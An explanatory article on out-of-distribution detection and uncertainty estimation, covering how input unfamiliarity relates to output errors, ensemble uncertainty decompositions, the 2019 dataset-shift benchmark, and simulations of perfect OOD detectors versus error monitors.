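# Out-of-distribution detection and the reliability of what generative models produce

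## Unfamiliar inputs and unreliable outputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. Its usual purpose is safety. A self-driving car that meets a scene absent from its training data should warn the driver and hand over control. An app that sorts photographs of food should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, gives both examples and dates the term to 2017.

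Detection methods were developed around classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. Generative models instead produce something new, such as a translation, a prose answer, a picture or a chemical structure. Their users mostly want to know whether the output is correct, and the familiarity of the input is at best a clue to that. Treating it as a clue assumes that networks do well on data similar to their training data and badly on the rest, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) dispute in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. In text generation, the same assumption supports warning users about unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detector for summarisation and translation, describes the aim as spotting these inputs so that the system can tell the user that no output is possible. A user who sees no such notice may infer that the output is sound,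 but the safety of that inference depends on how errors are divided between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible piece of data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Dataset shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

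The difference can take two forms. Under semantic shift, new categories appear. For example, a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" receives a photograph of an aeroplane, so either answer would be wrong. Under covariate shift, the data looks different but the right answer stays the same, as when a model trained to read handwritten digits receives typed ones. Yang and colleagues report that most research focuses on semantic shift, because a good model should cope with covariate shift. Medical imaging is one exception they give, since a hospital may prefer a model that refuses anything unusual. They also offer a second definition, under which an input is OOD if the model cannot generalise to it or should not try. This definition depends more on whether the model can answer correctly than on where the input came from.

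A detector computes an OOD score, a number meant to be higher for OOD inputs than for in-distribution ones, and flags every input whose score passes a threshold. The simplest score for a classifier increases as the probability of its top label decreases.

Researchers usually evaluate a detector's score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases that the detector flags against the share of negative cases it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank cases in the wrong order, so OOD inputs look more ordinary than familiar ones.

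An evaluator can count either OOD inputs or wrong outputs as positives, and the same score can do well on one and poorly on the other. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that a classifier's uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether the input is foreign. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several objects, so classifiers are unsure about them even though the training data came from the same collection. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to tell these photographs from truly foreign ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

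### What makes an output correct

A generative model learns a probability distribution over texts, images or other objects and produces new samples from it. Most generative models in daily use are conditional, meaning that their output depends on an input such as a prompt or a source sentence. An unconditional model has no such input. For example, an image generator trained on portraits turns random noise into a new portrait on each run. The noise always comes from the same distribution, whether the portrait turns out well or badly, so an input detector has nothing useful to test. The quality of the output has to be judged from the output itself or from the model's internal workings.

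A reliable output is one that is correct by the standard of its task, and the standards differ a good deal.

A translation should preserve the meaning of its source, and many different sentences can do so. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, remark that a bad translation is hard to define objectively. BLEU, the common automatic measure, scores a translation by its word overlap with a reference translation. A high score indicates a good translation, but a low score may only mean that the model chose other words. Speech transcription is easier to judge because there is one right transcript.

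*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines a hallucination as a response that falls outside the set of factually correct responses to a prompt. (In wider use, a hallucination is any plausible output that is false or that its source does not support, so a summary can contain one by adding a true fact that the article never mentioned.) That set isn't available when the model is running, so a detector must estimate whether the response belongs to it from the prompt, the response and the model's internal activity. The paper adapts OOD methods to do this and reports better results than a range of existing detectors on reasoning tasks. This is some evidence that the two problems share techniques, but it does not make them the same problem, since the adapted score uses the response as well as the prompt.

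A generated image often has no reference to be compared with. It is valid if it could pass for one of the real images the model is supposed to imitate, which a picture of a six-fingered hand usually could not. If there was a prompt, the image must match that too. A generated molecule must first be chemically valid. Software can check whether every atom has a permissible number of bonds, which for carbon normally means four. Determining whether the compound is stable, or binds to the protein a chemist has in mind, takes a simulation or a laboratory. Resemblance to the training data is a poor substitute for these checks, because a generator that merely copied known molecules would match the data perfectly and be useless for finding new ones.

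### A thousand requests

Suppose that a generative model receives 900 familiar requests and 100 unfamiliar ones, and gets 10% of the familiar requests and 40% of the unfamiliar ones wrong. In this invented example, the usual assumption that unfamiliar inputs lead to more errors holds strongly, since the model is four times as likely to get an unfamiliar request wrong. It makes 90 errors on familiar requests and 40 on unfamiliar ones, for a total of 130, or 13% of all requests.

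A perfect OOD detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar requests and nothing else. Discarding the outputs for those requests would remove 40 of the 130 errors, along with 60 correct outputs. The remaining 900 outputs would still contain 90 errors, so the error rate would fall from 13% to 10%.

The detector's AUROC is 1 when the positives are unfamiliar requests, but about 0.62 when the same flags are used to identify wrong outputs. A better OOD method could not raise the second figure, because the detector already separates unfamiliar requests from familiar ones without error. A perfect error detector would discard only the 130 wrong outputs.

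The result depends on the gap between the two error rates and on the number of familiar requests. If the model were wrong on 1% of familiar requests and 90% of unfamiliar ones, the same detector would remove 90 of 99 errors, along with 10 correct outputs. If the two rates were equal, the detector would not change the error rate. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which that model is correct. They argue that a monitor should be judged against this scope, for which familiarity is only a proxy.

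Both kinds of case occur in real models. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on yes-or-no questions about photographs from COCO, a standard collection. It classes some objects as OOD because they are marginal to the scene or appear in an odd form. It classes others as in-distribution but hard because an object-detection program was unsure about them. The open model LLaVA-NeXT-8B was right on 89.9% of ordinary in-distribution questions, 74.5% of OOD ones and only 56.7% of hard in-distribution ones. Five of the nine models followed this order, doing worst on the hard in-distribution questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on the hard in-distribution questions (82.5%) than on the OOD ones (70.5%). The type of question that caused the most errors therefore varied between models, even though the labels were the same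 for all of them.

Accuracy also varied with the type of question. On in-distribution images, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.8% when it had to identify whether an object was present, 48.3% when it had to count, and 30.8% when the question required logical reasoning. The question is part of the input, so the harder questions may themselves have been unfamiliar, but this is hard to test without knowing the model's training distribution.

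### Where the training distribution ends

The boundary of the training distribution is vague even for small, public datasets. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, step by step. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at the first step, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the images leave the distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the training examples are the only data whose status is beyond dispute.

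Large generative models make it harder to tell which inputs are unfamiliar, because their training data come from a large part of the web. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) says researchers must assume that some foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications) were trained on all the data available at the time. A test set that was public before then may be in the training data. Blocking known sources helps little, since text spreads from site to site. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that excluding the web pages behind MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, reduced its contamination by just 1.5%. The same review notes that developers disclose too little about their data for an outsider to guarantee that a model was not trained on a given item or a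 close variant of it.

Lin and colleagues tried to verify that their supposedly OOD pairs of image and object were absent from models' training data. They began with 93 open vision-language models and kept the 50 whose makers had used COCO and disclosed enough about the training data. For each model, they measured how many of the pairs had a counterpart in the training annotations. The overlap was below 5% for 49 of the 50 models, allowing for statistical error, but below 2% for only 27. They could not audit GPT-4o or Google's Gemini, but both lost about as much accuracy on the OOD questions as two open models did. Lin and colleagues therefore argued that the questions were probably OOD for GPT-4o and Gemini too.

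A loss of accuracy is weak evidence that images were unfamiliar, because hard but familiar images also reduce accuracy, as the paper's own comparison shows. And if researchers treat errors as proof that an input was unfamiliar, they can't use the same data to measure how often unfamiliar inputs cause errors.

Another approach is to train a small model on data whose contents are well understood. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then add one typo to each of a chosen percentage of words. Because the model reads character by character, a typo cannot change how the text is split into units, and the amount of unfamiliar input is known. The experiment is well controlled but simplified, and it does not show which requests are unfamiliar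 to a commercial chatbot.

### Likelihood, perplexity and confidence

With no clear boundary to test against, one can turn to the probabilities that the model itself computes. The likelihood of a piece of data is the probability, or for continuous data such as images the probability density, that a model assigns to it. Most language models are autoregressive: they produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. The likelihood of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is then a product over its $L$ tokens,

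$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{l-1}, x).$$

A text's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, none of which is greater than one, so long texts have low likelihoods almost regardless of content. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a three-token answer has probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its likelihood is 0.09 and its perplexity is about 2.2, as if the model had been choosing at each step among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Text with a low perplexity is probable under the model but may still be false. A common misconception in fluent prose can easily have a lower perplexity than an accurate sentence in clumsy prose.

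Confidence is the probability a system assigns to an output being right, and calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the outputs are right. If a system assigns 80% to a large batch of claims and 80% of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that confidence will help distinguish correct outputs from errors. In the example of the thousand requests, a system that assigned 87% to every output would be calibrated, since 870 of the 1,000 are correct. But its confidence would not help find the errors, and its AUROC for that purpose would be 0.5.

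Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of inputs. If the developers had tuned the system on familiar requests alone, it would assign 90% confidence to every output. That figure would be right for the 900 familiar requests but thirty percentage points too high for the 100 unfamiliar ones.

Conversely, a score can separate cases well without being a believable probability. Yang and colleagues give the example of ODIN, an early OOD detector that divides a classifier's raw outputs by a large constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. Calibration methods use a much lower temperature, chosen so that the probabilities match the frequency of correct answers on in-distribution data. ODIN's temperature is meant to widen the gap between the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs, and the resulting numbers may be meaningless as measures of confidence.

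### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

A prediction may be spread out because the task allows several answers or because the model learned too little about this kind of input. A single model's probabilities aren't enough to distinguish these causes, but a deep ensemble can do so to some extent. It averages the predictions of several networks trained in the same way from different random starting points.

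The measure of spread is entropy. For probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, in units called nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely, which for two tokens gives $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With $M$ members whose predictions are $p^{(1)}, \ldots, p^{(M)}$ and whose average is $\bar{p}$, the entropy $H$ of the average splits exactly:

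$$H[\bar{p}] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p^{(m)}] + I.$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, which Malinin and Gales call data uncertainty and others call aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$, called knowledge uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member. It measures how much one would learn about the next token, on average, from being told which network to consult. It is zero when all members predict the same distribution and grows as they disagree.

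Two members and two possible tokens are enough to see how the split behaves.

| Predictions of the two members | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first row, each network gives one option a fairly high probability, but the networks favor different options. The average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, of which 0.37 is disagreement. The second row has the same average and no disagreement, but its total is also the same, so total uncertainty alone cannot distinguish the two rows. One would hope to see the second result when a translator could equally well write "begin" or "start", because the uncertainty is real and either choice is correct.

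The sums cannot be computed in full for whole sentences, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{89}$ different outputs of twenty tokens. Researchers instead estimate the entropies from a handful of outputs that the ensemble generates.

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between networks, which is meant to reveal inputs unlike the training data, fades as in-distribution data accumulate. With unlimited data of one kind, a Bayesian model (which keeps a range of parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit) would narrow down to a single setting, and its knowledge uncertainty would vanish for every input, even unfamiliar ones. In a small experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, they found that detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument applies less directly to deep ensembles, whose networks do not literally follow the Bayesian recipe,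 but it shows that agreement between members does not prove that an input is familiar.

An ensemble's members can agree confidently on a wrong output. If the token with probability 0.99 in the third row of the table is wrong, total uncertainty is still 0.06 nats and disagreement is still zero. Such an error is plausible because the members learn from the same data and can all learn a mistake that is common in it. No threshold on either quantity could flag this error without also flagging every correct prediction that the ensemble makes with the same confidence.

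## Deep ensembles and the 2019 dataset-shift benchmark

The members of a deep ensemble share some errors, so it takes experiments to show how much ensembles help in practice. In 2019 a team from Google and DeepMind compared them with other methods on data that shifted step by step away from the training data. Ensembles did best overall, but the comparison included only classifiers.

### How a deep ensemble works

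*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which are harder to implement and slower to train. Engineers already combined networks to improve accuracy, and the paper's new idea was to use the combination to measure uncertainty.

1. Choose a network design and a loss function that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.
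2. Create several copies of the network, five by default, and give each one different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. Run a new input through all the copies and average their probabilities. The label with the highest average is the prediction, and that average is its confidence.

The usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, is already a proper scoring rule. If 70% of the images that look a certain way show cats, a network minimises this loss on them by giving "cat" a probability of 70%.

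Members of a deep ensemble differ because each starts from different random weights. Training can reach many different solutions, so the networks make partly different errors. Older ensembles often trained each member on a random resample of the data instead, but such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made deep ensembles worse.

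On ImageNet, a single network mislabeled 22.2% of test images, an ensemble of five mislabeled 19.1% and an ensemble of ten mislabeled 18.7%, so five networks gave almost nine-tenths of the improvement that ten did. The researchers also trained ensembles on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on letters. As they added networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation and averages many runs of a single network with random units switched off.

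### The data and the measures

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested the method on a larger scale. Lakshminarayanan was a member of this team too. They compared ensembles of ten networks with six alternatives:

- a single ordinary network;
- temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant chosen on held-out familiar data;
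- Monte Carlo dropout;
- stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a range for each weight and averages over weights drawn from those ranges;
- versions of dropout and variational inference that apply only to the network's last layer.

The 2019 benchmark includes MNIST digits rotated and shifted by increasing amounts, and photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet altered in 16 ways, such as blur and fog, at five levels of intensity. This gives 80 altered versions of each photograph test set. For text, a classifier was trained on ten of the topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, and tested on the other ten as shifted data. The advertising task uses 37 million records from the company Criteo to predict whether a user will click. Shift was created by replacing a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

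The benchmark also tested classifiers on data that fit none of their labels. The digit classifiers received letters, the CIFAR-10 classifiers received photographs of house numbers, and the newsgroup classifiers received sentences from an unrelated collection.

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly. The Brier score also takes the model's probabilities into account. For each input, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the right label and 0 for every other. For a photograph of a cat, probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse give a score of 0.14, while 0.1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for horse give 1.46. Scores range from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one.

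The expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. As in the example of the thousand requests, a model can have a low expected calibration error even if its confidence scores are useless for finding its mistakes.

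None of these measures works on fully out-of-distribution inputs, because those inputs have no correct label. For them, the team plotted the entropy and confidence of the predictions. They also mixed in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs and measured accuracy among the predictions above each confidence level.

The benchmark covers much more than detecting foreign data. The damaged photographs still have correct labels, so researchers can use them to test whether a classifier's confidence falls in step with its accuracy, which is close to what a user needs to know.

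### What happened as the data shifted

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. The table gives results over the altered versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and lower is better in every column. The upper quartile is the value a method exceeded on the worst quarter of the altered test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median Brier score | CIFAR-10: calibration error, lower quartile | CIFAR-10: calibration error, upper quartile | ImageNet: median Brier score | ImageNet: calibration error, upper quartile |
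|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.723 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.029 | 0.187 | not reported | not reported |
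| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.058 | 0.275 | 0.766 | 0.148 |

Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on shifted data, as temperature scaling shows. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was lower than the ensemble's at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031) but much higher at the upper quartile (0.180 against 0.110). The constant that suited undamaged photographs no longer suited heavily damaged ones. On the advertising data, temperature scaling had a slightly worse median Brier score than the uncorrected network (0.391 against 0.385).

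Ensembles had the best median Brier score on both photograph collections and on the advertising data. They were also the only method with consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar newsgroup topics. On MNIST, however, variational inference was the best method by a wide margin under heavy shift, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits and the team found it hard to get working on larger datasets. On the advertising data, ensembles had only average calibration error, and dropout had a better Brier score once the team randomised more than 60% of the categorical values.

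Results on out-of-distribution data were mixed. Most methods made confident predictions on letters after training on digits. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy. This is weak evidence in its favour, because any method that makes all its predictions less confident will have high entropy on such data. A harder test used DNA sequences from ten known and sixty unknown classes of bacteria. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

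An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computing time to train and run as one network. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that five gave most of the benefit.

### Could one larger network do the same?

An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters (the units that detect visual patterns) in their CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and heavy shift, and the team concluded that size probably did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

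Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with single networks of equal performance. They first examined whether disagreement between members reveals shifted data. For a prediction $p$, they measured uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is zero when one label has all the probability. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction $\bar{p}$ then splits in much the same way as entropy does:

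$$U(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p^{(m)}) + V.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the labels. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total is 0.5, of which 0.18 is the members' own uncertainty and 0.32 is their disagreement, $V$.

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, as earlier researchers had found, but each member was also less sure of those images on its own. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure, they found nearly the same level of disagreement. Any difference was either a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the members' individual uncertainty.

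The variance $V$ also equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score falls below its members' average score. In the example above, if the first label is correct, the two members score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82, and the ensemble scores 0.5, which is 0.32 lower. Abe and colleagues used this link to test whether ensembling improves predictions on the same images as enlarging a network does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common design for image classifiers, with one wider network. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. Image by image, their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

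They also compared how well ensembles and single networks handle shifted images. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images is a good predictor of accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, so their better results on shifted images were about what their better results on familiar images would predict. The same was true of Brier scores, and ensembles that mixed different designs had no extra advantage.

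These findings conflict less with the 2019 benchmark than they seem to. The wider networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested did not gain accuracy under the heavier shifts, so they did not match an ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match one can be difficult. They still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a model, but warn against treating disagreement among an ensemble's members as a reliable measure of uncertainty.

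Their result has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, analyses a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns. It proves that when each member has more adjustable features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Disagreement among members then measures how much a prediction would change if the model were larger. It matches a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features. The proof covers numerical prediction with little or no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and real networks follow the pattern only approximately.

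Other evidence favors ensembles. The shifted test sets of Abe and colleagues contained only classes that the networks had learned, which leaves open how ensembles compare on classes they had not learned. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this with ImageNet classifiers, though not as a direct reply. They measured how many photographs of unlearned classes the classifiers accepted as familiar. Enlarging a network only sometimes reduced that number, whereas combining two networks reduced it reliably. Their detector averaged the members' uncertainty scores and did not use disagreement, so this benefit is compatible with Abe and colleagues' doubts about disagreement.

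Xia and Bouganis also reduced the computation required by running the second network only when the first network's uncertainty is close to the threshold for rejecting an image. With an error limit of 5%, a single ResNet-50 could classify 54.2% of ImageNet images and an ensemble of two could classify 57.5%. Running the second network selectively reached 57.0% with about 20% more computation than one network.

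### From labels to generated outputs

Each classifier in the benchmark chose from a fixed list of labels, at most one of which was correct, so it risked an error when it spread its probability over several labels. But a translation model may spread its probability over several correct translations of the same sentence.

Suppose one translator gives probability 0.4 to each of two correct sentences and 0.2 to a wrong one. Another gives 0.8 to the first correct sentence and 0.2 to the wrong one. If each samples sentences with these probabilities, both are wrong one time in five. But if an evaluator counts only the first sentence as correct, their Brier scores are 0.56 and 0.08. The first translator's score is worse because it divides its probability between two correct sentences.

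The closed list of labels also makes it clear when an input is foreign, because none of the labels fits it. A photograph of a house number has no correct label among the ten in CIFAR-10, so high uncertainty is the right response. But a translation model may still correctly translate a sentence on an unfamiliar subject using words it knows, so rejecting every such sentence would discard some good translations.

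Another difference is that the benchmark scores probabilities, while the user of a generator receives only an output. Suppose a language model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 days the same probability. Over many such people, its probabilities would be well calibrated. But each sentence it writes would name one day, and on average 364 of every 365 such sentences would be wrong. A classifier in the same position would assign its answer a confidence of about 0.3%, and any sensible threshold would reject it, whereas a reader of the generated sentence sees the date without the probability.

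A classifier ensemble can be more accurate than any of its members because it takes the top label of their averaged predictions, but averaging does not have the same effect on generated objects. Drawing one picture from the average of several image generators' distributions is equivalent to choosing a generator at random and using its picture, so the result is faulty as often as the members' pictures are on average. Averaging the pictures themselves would be no better, since a blend of two portraits is usually a blur. Language models can avoid this equivalence by averaging their probabilities at every token, but the ensemble still has to produce one text from those probabilities.

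The benchmark's figures also summarize whole test sets, and confidence that is right on average can be much too high for one group of inputs. A company that sorts thousands of photographs a day can use a known average error rate to plan for mistakes, but a patient can't use it to determine whether a single translated dosage instruction is correct.

Some of the benchmark's findings and methods also apply to language models. At each step, a language model is a classifier over a fixed vocabulary, so we can calculate an ensemble's uncertainty in the usual way. Malinin and Gales built their measures for translation and speech on this basis. The failure of temperature scaling under dataset shift is also a good reason to distrust any confidence score that a developer has tuned only on familiar prompts.

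### Ensembles of language models

Ensembles of small classifiers are still in use. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats deep ensembles and approximations that need less compute as two of the five main families of methods. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the original deep-ensemble method to separate real detections from false ones, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the members' probabilities.

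Ensembles of large models are expensive to train and may also understate uncertainty. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that knowledge uncertainty, the part that comes from disagreement between models, collapses as models grow. He suggested that a large network may already behave like an ensemble of smaller ones, so that several large networks disagree less. He recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting image networks into varied sub-models.

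Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this effect in families of openly available language models and in small models of their own. They measured disagreement by how much combining models lowers next-token loss. In most families, they combined models that differed only in random initialization and data order. Disagreement shrank slowly as model size increased. They estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces it by about 17% to 37%.

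This measure does not detect the errors that members share, which shrank faster. For the Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 24% and shared error by about 47%. Disagreement would then account for a growing share of next-token error as models get larger. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.

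Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see this as a challenge to the claim that one larger model can replace an ensemble. Their comparison only partly supports that challenge. At the same total size or training compute, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the single larger model, though the gap generally narrowed as models grew. On specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where disagreement was often several times higher, some ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model. All these results concern next-token loss, so they don't show how often disagreement would expose a false answer.

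Because training several large models from scratch is expensive, developers may train one model most of the way and then continue it as several copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent models would show, and copies that separate for the last tenth lose about 82%. An even cheaper method, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones for each copy. It reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with training all the weights of each copy from the same starting point. Members of such an ensemble may agree simply because they are still nearly the same model.

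## What a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss

All OOD scores, including those from deep ensembles, get some inputs wrong. To set this problem aside, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that never confuses familiar and unfamiliar images. They counted the classifier errors it would let through and found many in most of their tests.

### Model scope

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to an image $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ for the correct label. The classifier's scope is the set of images on which the two agree:

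$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

An ideal monitor accepts every image the network gets right and rejects every other one. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. Two networks trained on the same photographs usually make different errors, so they have different scopes and need different monitors, whereas a perfect OOD detector would accept and reject the same images for both.

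The scope and the training distribution can differ in two ways. A network may correctly label an unfamiliar image, such as a strongly brightened photograph of a cat, or mislabel an ordinary photograph that closely resembles its training data.

### Simulating the detector

The experiment used three collections of small images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The team paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained test images altered by an adversarial attack, a subtle change designed to make a network fail. This gave 27 OOD datasets and, with two network designs (DenseNet and ResNet), 54 test cases.

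The team had assembled the test sets, so it knew where every image came from. It used this knowledge to simulate a detector that rejected every image from the unfamiliar set and accepted every ordinary test image. The team then measured the detector's recall (the share of the classifier's errors that the detector rejected) and precision (the share of rejected images that were errors).

For images from new classes, the detector's precision was always 1, because a network has no correct label for such an image. Its median recall over the 18 cases was below 0.93, so in most cases the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on ordinary test images.

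This gap depends on how accurate the networks were. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), which used the same datasets and pretrained networks, reports that the DenseNet was right on 93% of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, 88% from SVHN and 73% from CIFAR-100. If a test mixes equal numbers of ordinary and foreign images, there are 7, 12 or 27 errors on ordinary images for every 100 foreign ones, and a perfect detector's recall is about 0.93, 0.89 or 0.79. Recall is lower when foreign images are rarer. If only one image in ten were foreign, as in the example of the thousand requests, recall with CIFAR-10 would be about 0.61.

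Recall was even lower for altered and attacked images, and precision fell well below 1. Both results are expected if the network labels many altered images correctly. Precision falls because flagging a correctly labeled image is a false alarm. Recall falls because the network makes fewer errors on unfamiliar images, so its errors on familiar ones, which the detector misses, make up a larger share of the total. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), standard detectors also typically fail to distinguish a corrupted image from one of a new class, so the same alarm can mean that no label fits or that the network's label may well be right.

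### Moving the boundary

Precision and recall also depend on where an evaluator draws the boundary of the training distribution. The team brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, which cut accuracy from 93.7% to 37.9%. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of these images at all four levels of brightness, and a detector follows the chosen boundary perfectly.

| Images that count as OOD | Recall of errors | Precision |
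|---|---|---|
| All three brightened levels | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| The two brightest levels | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| The brightest level only | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The network makes the same errors in every row, but the share that the "perfect" detector catches varies by a factor of two. Guérin and colleagues consider a stricter definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level. Someone still has to choose that level, and because the definition applies to a set of images, it can't be used to decide whether to reject a single image.

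### Comparing real monitors

The team also compared six existing monitors. Two use features, the numbers a network computes in the layer just before its output. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusting for how the features vary together. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. The other four monitors use the network's scores for the labels. One uses the confidence in the top label, another combines all the raw scores into a single "energy", and the remaining two compute these same measures after ReAct caps unusually high feature values.

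The team judged each monitor on finding OOD images and on finding the network's errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall of errors, but it did not clearly lead in recall of OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest for detecting errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore get a worse error detector.

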